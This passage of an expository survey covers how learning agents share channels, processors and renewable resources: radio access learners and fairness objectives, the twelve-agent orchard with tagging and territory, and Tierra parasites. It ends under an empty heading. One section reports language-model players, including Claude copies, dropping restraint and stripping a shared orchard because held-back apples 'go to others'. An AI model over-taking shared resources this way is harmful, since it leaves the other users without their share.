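*Deep-Reinforcement Learning Multiple Access for Heterogeneous Wireless Networks* (Yu, Wang and Liew, 2017) pairs a learner with a station that transmits on a fixed schedule, such as the same two slots in every ten. Nobody tells the learner that a schedule exists. In each slot it transmits or waits, then observes a success, a collision or silence. Its reward is 1 when any station succeeds and 0 otherwise, and it learns with a deep Q-network, as the players in Gathering did.

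With only one other station, these signals reveal everything that station does. If the learner waits, it detects either a successful transmission by the other station or silence. If it transmits, a collision means the other station was transmitting too, and a success means it wasn't. The network's input is the last 20 actions and outcomes, which cover two rounds of a ten-slot schedule, so the recent pattern indicates which slot comes next.

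Occasional random actions let the learner compare its options. When the pattern indicates that the next slot is free, transmitting earns 1 and waiting earns 0, so the learner's estimate for transmitting rises above that for waiting. When the next slot belongs to the scheduled station, transmitting causes a collision and earns 0, while waiting earns 1 because the other station's success also counts. The same situation returns ten slots later, and after enough rounds the learner transmits in the free slots and stays silent in the rest.

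Total throughput was very close to 1 for schedules that used from two to eight of every ten slots. In one comparison, the learner found the best strategy after about 10,000 slots, or ten seconds if a slot lasts a millisecond. A version without a neural network, which stored a separate estimate for every history, needed about 35,000 slots.

The learner stays out of scheduled slots because of how it is rewarded. If the reward counted only the learner's own successes, colliding and waiting would both earn 0 in those slots, and the learner would have no reason to stay out.

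### When filling gaps becomes hogging

Suppose instead that the other station transmits at random, with probability q in each slot, and the learner transmits with probability b. The learner can't know whether a slot is free until it has already transmitted. It succeeds with probability b(1 − q) and the other station with probability (1 − b)q, so the total is:

b(1 − q) + (1 − b)q = q + b(1 − 2q)

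If q is below 0.5, the total is highest at b = 1. With q = 0.3, the total rises from 0.3 without the learner to 0.7, while the other station's contribution falls from 0.3 to 0. The learner fills the 70 per cent of slots that were idle and destroys every message in the other 30 per cent.

If q is above 0.5, the total is highest at b = 0, so a learner that maximises the total should never transmit. A learner that counts only its own successes should transmit in every slot whatever q is. The two objectives therefore produce the same behaviour when q is below 0.5, and an observer could not tell from that behaviour which objective the learner had. A penalty for collisions can make the behaviour the same above 0.5 too. If a collision subtracts as much reward as a success adds, the learner's average reward is b(1 − q) − bq = b(1 − 2q), which is highest at the same b as the total.

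Yu and colleagues also tested three learners alongside one scheduled station and two stations that each transmitted at random in a tenth of slots. Total throughput was again near its maximum, but one learner could take every slot that the scheduled station left free, in which case the other two learners and both random stations got nothing.

To prevent this, they replaced the total with an objective called α-fairness. Each station's throughput x contributes x^(1−α)/(1 − α), or log x when α = 1, and the learner maximises the sum. Setting α to 0 gives the total, and setting it to 1 gives proportional fairness, which heavily penalises very low throughputs because log x falls without limit as x approaches 0. As α approaches infinity, the objective becomes maximising the smallest throughput.

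In the two-station example, the sum of logs is log b + log(1 − b) plus terms that don't depend on b, so it is largest at b = 0.5 for any q. The smaller of the two throughputs is highest when they are equal, at b = q. The table gives the results for q = 0.3. Its last column shows Harm, the fraction of its solo throughput that a user loses when another user joins. *Fair-Aurora* (2026), a study of learned control of internet traffic, uses this measure.

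| Objective | b | Learner | Other station | Total | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the other station alone | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Maximise the smaller throughput | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.3 |
| Proportional fairness | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Maximise the total | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 1 |

Even the equal split takes 30 per cent of what the other station had, so a fair learner can still harm it. This conflict doesn't arise when the other station follows a schedule, because filling exactly the free slots is best under all of these objectives and causes no Harm.

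The fair version came close to the best possible throughput for each station, but the learner also had to know whose message had succeeded, and a central gateway had to coordinate the three learners.

### Several learners on the same channels

*Deep Multi-User Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Dynamic Spectrum Access* (Naparstek and Cohen, 2017) showed why selfish learners can do badly as a group. A user's success rate is its probability of transmitting times the chance that everyone else on the channel is silent, so transmitting more often never lowers it. If users outnumber channels, everyone can end up transmitting in every slot. Users that share a channel then get nothing, but no user can do better by changing its behavior alone.

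They avoided this by training one network centrally and giving every user a copy. During training, any change that made one user transmit more often had the same effect on all the others, and the extra collisions reduced the reward. After training, each user acted independently, with information only about whether its own messages had got through. In groups of 3 to 11 users, throughput reached almost 0.8, about twice the 0.385 to 0.45 expected when users transmit at random with the best possible probability.

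The training objective had little effect on that total but greatly changed how it was divided. Users trained to maximise the total often split into a few that always transmitted and others that never did. Users trained on their own success got unequal shares, but all of them got something. Users trained for proportional fairness got nearly equal shares. The selfish objective was fairer than the cooperative one here because the total doesn't depend on which users contribute to it.

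The same problem appears in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs* (2025), where Wi-Fi access points learned from a shared reward. The access point most exposed to interference got very little channel access, because all of them still earned reward when it failed to transmit. Adding individual rewards gave it some opportunities to transmit but reduced total throughput.

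A split into permanent users and permanent abstainers can also arise outside radio. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites earlier work by Whitehead that predicts it for reinforcement learners deciding whether to visit a bar with limited room. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that agents can also use too little of a resource, even when they share evidence that its capacity has grown.

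The learning rule can change the outcome even when the reward stays the same. In *Can Bandits Learn to Share a Channel?*, Szczech, Wojnar and colleagues (2026) gave every station +1 for its own success, −1 for a collision and 0 for waiting. Their learners, called bandits, track how much reward each action brings but can't recognise patterns over time. With one form of Thompson sampling, which chooses actions by random draws from the learner's current beliefs, a single station took over the channel and throughput stayed near 1. With a softmax rule, which raises an action's probability gradually as the preference for it grows, all stations settled on nearly the same probability of transmitting. Throughput was then close to 1/e (about 0.37), the limit for a large network whose stations all transmit at random with equal probability.

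The collision penalty helps explain why capture lasts. Once one station transmits almost all the time, any other station that transmits loses a point nearly every time. The softmax result is less spontaneous than it may look, because Szczech and colleagues tuned the learners' settings for fairness as well as throughput.

Equal sharing costs much less when stations can take turns. Zhang, Botelho and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Dynamic Spectrum Access via Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured equality with Jain's index, (Σx)²/(NΣx²), which is 1 when all N throughputs are equal and 1/N when one agent has everything. Their fairness reward pays less for a success if the agent has recently transmitted a lot, and it penalises constant silence. They also gave each agent a slot counter to help it learn a rotation. The results for ten agents on one channel were:

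| Learner | Jain's index | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward for own successes | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Fairness reward, no slot counter | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Fairness reward with slot counter | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The counter mattered as much as the reward, because agents rewarded for sharing still need a way to avoid choosing the same slot. Zhang and colleagues left repeated runs for future work, so small differences between settings mean little. With nine agents on two channels, the index reached only 0.63.

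### When the owner comes back

Idle processors raise a similar problem over longer periods. In the sessions examined in *NotebookOS* (2025), users left their reserved graphics processors (GPUs) idle more than 81 per cent of the time. Lending them out is harmless only if the user who reserved them gets them back promptly.

*ModelLess* (2026) simulated this for language-model services by releasing a service's GPUs after 60 seconds without a request. This freed 47.8 per cent of GPU time in a regular week. Most of the freed time came in gaps longer than an hour, but the median gap lasted 62 seconds, and owners reclaimed each GPU about 99 times a day. With the simulation's recovery time of 5 seconds, the owner waits about 8 minutes a day for each GPU. If the borrower needs a minute to vacate the GPU, the wait is more than an hour and a half.

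A borrower may also fail to detect that the owner needs more capacity. *SOL* (2022) describes an agent that predicts how many processor cores a customer's programs will need in the next 25 milliseconds and lends out the rest. When the programs are using every core they have, the agent can't detect whether they needed more, and learning from that data would make it underestimate demand. It therefore tracks how often its predictions leave the customer without a spare core. A separate safeguard checks how long the customer's work waits for a core and returns all the cores if the wait is too long.

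The owner of a radio channel may have more to send than its transmissions suggest, because its own rules can make it wait. A station that uses exponential backoff waits a random number of slots between transmissions, from 0 to W − 1, and doubles W after each collision up to a limit. If W starts at 4 and can reach 16, the station at first transmits about once every 2.5 slots. A learner that transmits all the time would push it to about once every 8.5 slots. The station would then leave 88 per cent of slots free instead of 60 per cent, but only because its messages kept failing. The learner would cause part of the downtime it used, much as a player does by tagging a rival.

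An agent can get a larger share than its rival by using capacity the rival would have left idle, so unequal shares alone don't show that the rival lost out. In *Fair-Aurora*, a learned controller called Aurora shared a link with Cubic, a standard method that slows down when data goes missing. Aurora averaged 3.03 megabits per second, about 9.5 times Cubic's 0.32. Yet average Harm was 0.243, which means that Cubic lost about a quarter of what it would have had alone. Much of Aurora's lead apparently came from capacity that Cubic would have left unused. Harm varied widely over the 50 trials, with a standard deviation of 0.314, so Cubic lost far more in some of them.

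One attempt to make Aurora fairer by calibrating it against another copy of itself raised the ratio to 13 to 1, so fairness among copies may not carry over to other kinds of user. Copies can also share unfairly with each other. In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (2025), one of two connections using the learned controller Orca took more than twice the other's bandwidth in some settings.

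Measuring harm to an owner requires a model in which the owner can lose something. Naparstek and Cohen tested 100 learners on 50 channels belonging to primary users, who left each channel free half the time. The learners achieved higher rates than two competing methods, but the model treated the primary users' activity as unaffected by anyone else, so the test could not show whether the learners would block an owner's return.

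### Evolved timing of activity

Evolution can also lead competitors to be active at different times, even if no individual learns when its rivals are active. Gao, Morley‐Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Resource competition shapes biological rhythms and promotes temporal niche differentiation*, simulated two species that ate the same food, which arrived at a constant rate. Each individual made 20 moves a day and inherited a rhythm that set when its activity peaked and how strongly its moves were concentrated around that peak. Individuals with more stored energy were more likely to reproduce, and their offspring inherited the average of the parents' rhythms with small random changes.

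Both species started out most active at the same time of day. Food was scarcest then, because everyone was eating, and more plentiful just before and after. Individuals that peaked slightly early or late gathered more energy and had more offspring, and the two species shifted until their peaks were half a day apart. In separate runs with fixed rhythms, species active at opposite times both survived 2,000 days in 38 of 40 runs. One species always died out if both peaked together or were active evenly through the day.

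The simulation is good evidence that competition can produce such timing, but Gao and colleagues had fixed the rhythms at full strength in the runs where the two species came to be active at different times. When a single species could evolve the strength of its rhythm, it became active throughout the day. With two species, that strength drifted in no particular direction unless individuals also got more energy from each item of food at their peak hour. The researchers also adjusted birth rates so that neither species would die out by chance.

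Inactivity can evolve for other reasons too. Beckmann, McKinley and Ofria (2007) found that self-copying programs in Avida, a digital evolution platform, evolved to sleep as a resource slowly dwindled, even though they missed opportunities while asleep. *The evolution of sleep is inevitable in a periodic world* argues that a regularly changing environment is enough to favour cycles of rest. An evolved rhythm alone is therefore not evidence that a population is avoiding competitors.

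Animal studies provide stronger evidence that competition changes behaviour than that it drives evolution. Golden spiny mice are active by day where they live alongside common spiny mice, but they switch to the night when researchers remove the other species. This experiment is close to the test for exploited absence described earlier, and the mice pass it. But it shows individuals adjusting their behaviour, and Gao and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to prove that competition caused an evolved difference. *Widespread temporal niche partitioning in an adaptive radiation of cichlid fishes* compares 60 species from Lake Tanganyika and finds that those with similar habitats and diets are active at different times. Competition would explain that pattern, but a comparison of living species can't show that competition caused it.

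## Over-harvesting, conflict and territory among twelve learners

Perolat and colleagues had twelve learners share an orchard to see what trial and error alone would produce. Each learner earned reward only for its own apples, and, like the players in Gathering, they could not make agreements. Uncollected apples help others grow back, so taking every available apple ruins the orchard. On a radio channel, by contrast, filling every free slot is efficient because an unused slot is lost for good.

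### The orchard and its regrowth rule

An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects. An empty site can grow a new apple at any step, with a chance that depends on how many apples remain within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance per step | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| more than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |

The mean wait for an apple to regrow is 1 divided by its chance of regrowing at each step. A site with five apples nearby recovers ten times as fast as a site with one, and a stripped patch stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps.

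Every agent can fire a beam five squares wide, and a single hit removes another agent for 25 steps. The hit itself changes nobody's score, as in the two-player Gathering game. In earlier laboratory games, people could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues preferred removal because it affects play within the game, not just the scores. Unlike a fine, removal also leaves fewer agents picking apples.

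The learners are deep Q-networks with two hidden layers of 32 units each, and their share of random actions falls during training, just as it did for the players in Gathering. The published account gives two lengths for the beam, 10 and 20 squares, and two for an episode, 1,000 and 1,100 steps, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to settle both.

On a small map, where a single agent moving at random sometimes strips every tree, a lone learner kept its apples regrowing and came close to the best possible policy. The map for twelve agents is much larger. One agent can't strip it alone, but several harvesting at once easily can.

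### Four measures of a group

In a group, one agent's score reveals little about the state of the orchard. Perolat and colleagues therefore tracked four measures, where N is the number of agents, T the number of steps in an episode and Rⁱ the total reward of agent i:

- **Efficiency** is the group's total reward per step, ΣRⁱ/T. If twelve agents collect 50 apples each in 1,000 steps, it is 0.6.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality: 1 − ΣΣ|Rⁱ − Rʲ| / (2NΣRⁱ).
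- **Sustainability** is the average step at which agents collect their apples. Steady harvesting for 1,000 steps gives about 500, and steady harvesting that stops at step 500 because the apples have run out gives about 250.
- **Peace** is the average number of agents in the game at any moment. If each of the twelve spends a quarter of its time removed, it is 9.

If three agents collect 10, 20 and 30 apples, the differences between pairs are 10, 20 and 10, which add up to 40. The double sum counts each pair twice, giving 80. The denominator is 2 × 3 × 60 = 360, so equality is 1 − 80/360, or about 0.78. If one agent collected all 60 apples, the double sum would be 240 and equality would be 1/3. In general, the lowest possible value for N agents is 1/N, which is about 0.08 for twelve agents.

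None of the measures is enough alone, because equality is high when everyone gets almost nothing, and sustainability is high when agents collect a few apples late in the episode. The scales also vary between experiments. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) expresses sustainability as a fraction of the episode, so steady harvesting scores 0.5. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) divides peace by the number of agents, so its version runs from 0 to 1.

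### Plenty, collapse and recovery

For about the first 900 episodes, there were plenty of apples. The agents wandered and collected whatever they came across, too clumsily to do much damage, and efficiency was close to its peak. They gradually learned to head for dense patches. Peace rose as they also learned to stop firing, because removing a rival brings no benefit when there is enough for everybody.

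That rise may have helped cause what followed. At the start of training, the agents acted at random, so they must often have removed one another by accident. As these accidents became rarer, more agents were in the orchard at any moment, and each was getting better at harvesting.

Around episode 900 the apple supply collapsed. The agents had become so skilled at harvesting that apples had no time to grow back, and none remained about 500 steps into an episode. At the worst point, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they acted at random.

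Recovery began around episode 1500. When apples were very scarce, agents discovered that removing a rival let them take apples it would otherwise have taken. They then began to fire when apples were less scarce, and eventually even when they were fairly abundant. Peace fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability rose, and the apples now lasted through the whole episode. But after thousands of episodes of learning, efficiency and sustainability were only slightly higher than in the group's early, clumsy phase before the collapse.

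### Why fighting restored the apples

A removed agent picks nothing for 25 steps. With enough agents out of the game, the rest can harvest quickly without exhausting the supply. Perolat and colleagues describe this as pushing the effective population below the carrying capacity.

A simplified patch shows how much difference one agent can make. Suppose a patch has 12 sites, and ignore the distances between them, so that every apple in the patch counts as near every empty site. With n apples on the trees, the patch grows (12 − n) × p new apples per step, where p is the chance from the table of regrowth rates:

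| Apples on the trees | New apples per step |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 |

Suppose each agent picks 0.2 apples per step. Two agents take 0.4, and the patch settles at about 8 apples. Three take 0.6, and it settles at about 6, though a run of bad luck that pushed it down to 4 would destroy it because regrowth would then fall behind the harvest. Four take 0.8, which is more than the patch can ever produce, so they strip it. If one of the four keeps another out of the game, the remaining three can harvest indefinitely, barring such bad luck. But the removal has to come early, because once only two apples are left, even a single agent picking at its usual rate will finish the patch.

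The best evidence for this explanation is a comparison in which Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam. Agents trained without the beam ended training with considerably lower sustainability and often ran out of apples before the end of an episode. They had the same opportunity to learn restraint, so learned restraint can't account for the whole recovery.

The comparison doesn't show that the orchard's recovery depends only on the number of active agents. An agent that is chasing and aiming isn't picking apples, and one that keeps firing from the same spot may be protecting a particular patch. Another run could remove agents at random, as often and for as long as the learned policies do. If the orchard recovered just as well, the number of harvesters would be enough to explain the recovery.

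### Whether other learners recover

Caftory and colleagues reproduced both the collapse and the recovery with deep Q-learning. They then tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly, using experience just gathered under the current policy. The PPO learners also collapsed, but they did not recover, however long they trained and whichever settings were tried. Not all self-interested learners in this orchard therefore recover.

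They suspect that PPO fails because it keeps no old experience. Once every agent harvests greedily, PPO can learn only from new episodes of greedy harvesting, whereas deep Q-learning also draws on stored steps from earlier play. This might be right, but the timing fits poorly with the original experiment. If its agents stored about a hundred episodes, as the default players in Gathering did, they would have discarded everything from before the collapse long before episode 1500. Another possible reason for the difference is that the Q-learners kept taking a tenth of their actions at random, so they continued to hit other agents by accident and could discover the value of tagging.

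In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), two comparison methods peaked quickly in a game of the same kind, then fell to a much lower level and also failed to recover. Equality remained high throughout, so the agents shared the decline fairly evenly.

The resets matter too, because the twelve learners ruined their orchard hundreds of times and got a full one back each time. By contrast, *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for Sustainable Foraging Problem* (2024) describes agents that learn during a single life of up to 1,000 steps, choosing between greedy and moderate harvesting. Groups of ten mostly learned to harvest greedily, used up the resource and died. Agents without competitors usually did the same, so being alone doesn't guarantee restraint when an agent can't start again after using up the resource. With the slower of two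 learning methods, 16 per cent of these lone agents survived to the end, but only because they failed to learn the greedy strategy.

Some later versions of the game can't be used to test the recovery. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) replaced the removal beam with one that fines its target. Conflict in that version takes nobody out of the orchard, so it can't relieve pressure on the apples as described above.

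### One agent with a beam

Economists call a resource private when its owner can keep others out. An owner has reason to leave apples on the trees because it will collect the later harvest itself. Perolat and colleagues tested whether a learner would discover this by letting only one of the twelve agents fire in games on the open map.

That agent learned to hold a territory. It stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others, drove them off with the beam and generally kept a healthy supply of apples inside its area. In one typical episode it held a region in the lower left corner. The other eleven had most of the map but stripped it of apples, and the armed agent collected more than they did. This pattern appeared across runs with different random seeds.

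Nobody programmed the agent to defend an area or spare apples, or rewarded it for doing either. Perolat and colleagues compare the result with fisheries, where people have also divided a common resource into territories. The agent's task was much easier, however, because its neighbours could not hit back or take the territory from it. The experiment shows what an agent does with a large, permanent advantage, but not whether territories would form on an open map if all the agents were armed.

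The measurements also leave some doubt about why the armed agent succeeded. Its small range could reflect guarding, or only that an agent with plenty of apples nearby doesn't need to travel. An experimenter could test this by disabling the beam after training and leaving the policies otherwise unchanged. If guarding preserves the apples, the other agents should then enter and strip the area.

### Walls and the first agent to learn

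Walls can give an agent an advantage even when everyone is armed, because a single doorway is easier to guard than an open field. Perolat and colleagues compared four maps, each with all twelve agents able to fire:

- four walled regions with one entrance each;
- the same layout, but with the apples closer together in the top left region, so that they grow back faster there;
- four regions with two additional entrances each;
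- the same orchard with the interior walls taken out.

Three of the maps had identical apples in identical places, so the differences in outcomes between them come from the walls. Outcomes were more unequal where agents could more easily exclude others. This is better evidence than the run with one armed agent, because all the agents began with equal power.

To find out whether the same agent kept earning the most reward, the researchers picked the agent with the most reward in the first 1,000 episodes and followed it through the rest of training. It kept no advantage on the map with extra entrances or on the one without walls. On the basic single-entrance map, its lead lasted a long time but eventually faded. On the map with one richer region, the other agents never caught up.

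The early leader's advantage may have faded on the basic map because all four regions were alike, so an agent that learned to guard a doorway later could still find an equally good territory. If one region is much richer, its holder can keep rivals out, and they have no equally good region to go to. The fading lead does not mean that the agents became equal. With only four regions for twelve agents, others may have replaced or joined the early leader at the top while the rest remained poor.

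A lead chosen in this way partly reflects luck. Even if all twelve agents are equally good, the best one over any stretch will usually do less well afterwards, so some fading is expected. Luck is a poor explanation for the lead that persisted. A direct test would transfer the leader's policy to another agent, or start the leader outside the rich region, to separate the effect of what it had learned from the effect of where it happened to be.

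Inequality can arise without walls or weapons. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), two deep Q-learners had to avoid colliding, and their starting positions gave neither an advantage. They still settled into roles resembling a hawk and a dove, with one doing more than the other to avoid collisions.

*Kant-Q* (2026) describes a simulated fishery in which five learners all received the same team reward, which depended only on the total catch. They kept the fish alive for the full 12 months, but equality was 0.70, and they took more than a sustainable share in 16 per cent of agent-months. Like the radio users trained to maximise total throughput, they learned roughly how much to take as a group but split it unevenly.

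### Later orchards with walls

Later researchers turned the walled maps into standard tests. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, built an open orchard, one with two rooms that have a single entrance each, and one whose rooms have two entrances, so that guarding a room takes two agents. They trained PPO learners on each map, either on their own rewards or on a reward that all of them shared:

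| Map | Return with own reward | Return with shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 420 |
| Rooms with one entrance | 71 | 338 |
| Rooms with two entrances | 69 | 342 |

The walls made almost no difference to the selfish learners. They left fewer than two apples on average on every map, while learners with a shared reward left about 18 to 24. If a few selfish learners had held rooms and harvested them sustainably, both the returns and the number of remaining apples should have been higher on the maps with doors to guard.

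Three differences from the 2017 experiment could explain why this did not happen. The newer agents learn with PPO, which stayed in the collapse when Caftory and colleagues tried it. Apples also grow back more slowly in the newer orchard. The chance of regrowth is at most 0.025 per step, and 0.001 when one apple is nearby, so the mean waits are 40 and 1,000 steps, compared with 10 and 100 in the original. In the runs behind Guo and colleagues' main training curves, all agents use copies of one network, so no agent can learn to guard a door before the others do. Slow regrowth could matter most, because a guard that arrives late would have little left to protect.

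An earlier benchmark gives weak evidence that walls can matter to selfish learners after all. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) tests trained agents with unfamiliar partners, and self-interested agents did better on average across its games than agents trained on shared reward. The listed exceptions include the open orchard and the orchard with two entrances per room, but not the one with a single entrance per room. That would fit the idea that an agent that can hold a room alone doesn't need to care about the others. But the list gives only examples, and the scores also depend on how the unfamiliar partners behave.

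Territory can also exist without a renewable supply. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes two games in which players claim areas for reward by colouring them. One map has separate rooms that suggest a natural division. On the other, players can either find a peaceful division or permanently destroy territory so that nobody can use it. Neither game has a stock that a careful owner could preserve, so researchers can use them to study boundaries alone.

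### Who gains from tagging

Perolat and colleagues used the Schelling diagram mentioned earlier to see who gains from tagging in a group of twelve. They compared two learned policies, one that tags and one that doesn't. The diagram plots a tagger's earnings, a non-tagger's earnings and the average earnings of all twelve against the number of non-taggers.

After 3,000 episodes of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers in every possible mix. A self-interested agent should therefore tag regardless of what the others do, so the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no agent would gain by changing only its own choice, is for all twelve to tag. However, the average return was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers.

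Some invented numbers show how both can be true:

| Non-taggers | A tagger earns | A non-tagger earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | – | 60 |
| 7 | 120 | 55 | 82 |
| 12 | – | 45 | 45 |

A group without taggers does badly because everyone harvests at once. Five taggers keep enough agents away to protect the apples, but the non-taggers earn less than half as much as the taggers, so they have a strong incentive to start tagging too. If they all do, agents spend much of their time aiming at one another or sitting out, and average earnings fall from 82 to 60. In the real diagram, too, the group does best with a mix of two unequal classes.

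The incentives changed during training. After 500 episodes, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered the returns of all the other agents. This fits the explanation based on the number of harvesters, since the replacement picks apples and removes nobody. After 3,000 episodes, once there were more than five non-taggers, replacing another tagger with a non-tagger raised the remaining taggers' returns and lowered those of the other non-taggers. This is probably because the taggers faced one fewer opponent with a beam, while the non-taggers had to share their apples with another harvester.

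The diagram shows tagging always earning more reward than not tagging, but this result covers only the two policies compared, at this stage of training. A non-tagging agent that had learned to dodge well, or to harvest where taggers seldom go, might earn as much as a tagging agent.

Guo and colleagues drew the same kind of diagram for restraint. They trained cooperators on a shared reward and defectors on individual rewards. In all three orchards, an agent did better by cooperating if everyone else cooperated, but by defecting if some of the others defected. In the terms introduced earlier, the agents had reason to defect out of fear but not greed.

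On the open map, one defector could do severe damage, because it took the last apple in patch after patch while the cooperators held back. When the map was split into two rooms, damage that severe required more than one defector. A lone defector that has stripped one room must find the entrance to the other before it can continue. Walls can therefore protect part of an unguarded supply by slowing down whoever is destroying the rest.

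### Are weaker agents displaced?

In the commons experiment, the run with one armed agent comes closest to displacement. The other eleven agents lost access to part of the map, but they kept most of it and over-harvested what they kept. Their low returns had at least two causes, and the armed agent was responsible only for the loss of access.

Perolat and colleagues also drew Schelling diagrams for three kinds of mixed groups. The first mixed fast agents with slow ones, the second mixed agents that had two hidden layers of 32 units with agents that had a single layer of 5, and the third mixed agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9. They present these diagrams as examples of the method and draw no conclusion about which agents win.

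The slope of the slow agents' curve in such a diagram could show whether strong agents harm weak ones. If a slow agent's return falls each time a fast agent replaces one of its slow companions, the fast agents are harming it. A flat curve would mean that slow agents collect less only because they are slow. A gap between the two curves is not enough to show harm, because a slow agent would collect fewer apples than a fast one even if neither affected the other.

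A falling return would still not amount to displacement. The diagrams don't include positions, so they can't show whether fast agents push slow ones out of the good patches or just reach single apples first. Agents also can't disappear from this game, because there are always twelve, and one that earns nothing returns in the next episode with the same chance to play. Small networks can't become rarer, because no agent leaves offspring. Weaker agents could disappear only if the game included some form of selection, such as death by starvation or copying of successful agents.

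The two options in these diagrams also differ from tagging and not tagging, because an agent can change whether it fires but a slow agent can't decide to be fast. Even if fast agents earned more in every mix, we couldn't predict from that what slow agents will do. But a designer deciding which agents to release into a shared world might then have a reason to make each new one faster than the last.

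### One restrained player among five

Language models start with general knowledge about shared resources, and they can write down what they learn. The *OpenSocialJax* experiments put five players in an orchard with six patches, where apples of different colours and ripeness have hidden values and regrowth rates. Each group played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map and carried notes from one trial to the next, but the players could not talk to each other.

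Eight models were tested, each playing in teams of five copies of itself. Most teams stripped the trees early in every trial and did not improve with experience. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 made the apples last much longer, because the players worked out that it was worthwhile to wait for regrowth. But their orchard lasted longest in the second trial, then ran out sooner and sooner. From the third trial on, nearly all of these copies reasoned the same way, noting that holding back was not worthwhile because the others would take the apples anyway.

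The experimenters then put five different models in one group, including one Claude player. The group exhausted the orchard as quickly as the worse teams had, and Claude's return fell to the level of the others. Claude still picked apples at their most valuable stage but stopped leaving any to regrow. It wrote in one of its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others," which was accurate. In a companion game about cleaning a river, where one player's work can keep the apples growing for everyone, the same model kept contributing even though this lowered its own return.

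The Q-learners of 2017 over-harvested at first and recovered over thousands of episodes, whereas Claude's teams began with restraint and moved back towards greed within five trials. The experiments differ too much in length and rules to show which kind of agent would do better in the end. Each model also played only three orchards, so the rise and fall between trials could partly be chance. The regrowth rule explains the mixed group's result more simply, because a player that leaves apples on a tree gains only if they are still there when it comes back.

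## Programs that take processor time and memory from other programs

Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer whose programs copy themselves into a memory of fixed size. Tierra deletes some programs whenever the memory fills up, so they can disappear for good, unlike the agents in the orchards. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) reports that some programs soon began to reproduce by running other programs' code, and that later ones took over other programs' processors.

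### How Tierra works

Tierra's memory holds about 60,000 instructions, the small steps of a program, such as adding one to a number or copying one memory cell to another. Each program has its own simulated processor, which stores a few working numbers and an instruction pointer, the address of the next instruction to carry out. Since the real computer can run only one of these processors at a time, a scheduler called the slicer gives each program a short turn in rotation.

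A program can write only to its own block of memory and to a block it reserves for its offspring. But it can read and run any other program's code.

Programs in Tierra jump to other instructions by searching for patterns. Two of Tierra's 32 instructions do nothing and serve only as marks, written 0 and 1. To jump to the pattern 1100, a program gives the opposite pattern, 0011, and Tierra looks for the nearest 1100. The search usually covers 200 to 400 instructions, so it can end inside a neighbouring program's code.

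When about 80 per cent of the memory is full, a routine called the reaper deletes programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom. A program moves up when one of its instructions fails and down when it completes certain difficult ones, so faulty programs tend to be deleted early.

Tierra also introduces errors. It flips one random bit in memory for about every 10,000 instructions it carries out, and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. Instructions also occasionally produce the wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

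Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which could only copy itself. It finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves that much memory, calls its copying code and releases the copy as a separate program. This takes 839 steps the first time and 813 after that. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 of these programs had filled enough of the memory for the reaper to start removing programs.

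### A parasite from one flipped bit

In the ancestor, 1100 marks the start of the copying code and 1110 marks the end of the program. Flipping one bit turns the first mark into the second. A program with this error stops measuring itself too early, at 45 instructions, and produces a child of that length, which has no copying code.

The child can't reproduce alone, but if an ancestor is nearby, the child's search for a copy routine finds the one in the ancestor's memory. The child's processor runs that routine, makes a copy of the child and then returns to the child's own instructions. Ray calls such a program a parasite. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps of a run.

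A parasite harms its host by competing with it for memory. It runs the host's copying code on its own processor, so the host keeps its code and loses no processor turns. In the program listings in Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the ancestor's copying code takes ten steps for each instruction it copies. Copying a parasite therefore takes about 450 steps and copying an ancestor about 800, so parasites can fill newly freed memory faster.

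Parasites still can't take over completely, because they need hosts within reach. When hosts become scarce, the parasites' searches fail, and each failure moves them up the reaper's queue. As the parasites die off, the hosts recover, and the numbers of both rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey. Ray ran these tests with mutation switched off, so the cycles did not depend on either side evolving.

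Some 79-instruction programs resisted parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then disappeared, whereas the same parasite coexisted with the ancestor indefinitely. Resistant programs dominated some populations for long periods, until a 51-instruction parasite invaded. It descended directly from the original parasite, with one instruction replaced by seven others. Ray tested fourteen other 51-instruction programs against the resistant hosts and none could invade, so the new parasite's success depended on its particular code.

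Parasites can also keep a population varied. Ray started one community with 20 kinds of host, each of a different length, and after 30 million steps only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 kinds remained, including the parasite. He describes only one run of each, so chance could account for part of the difference.

### Capturing a processor

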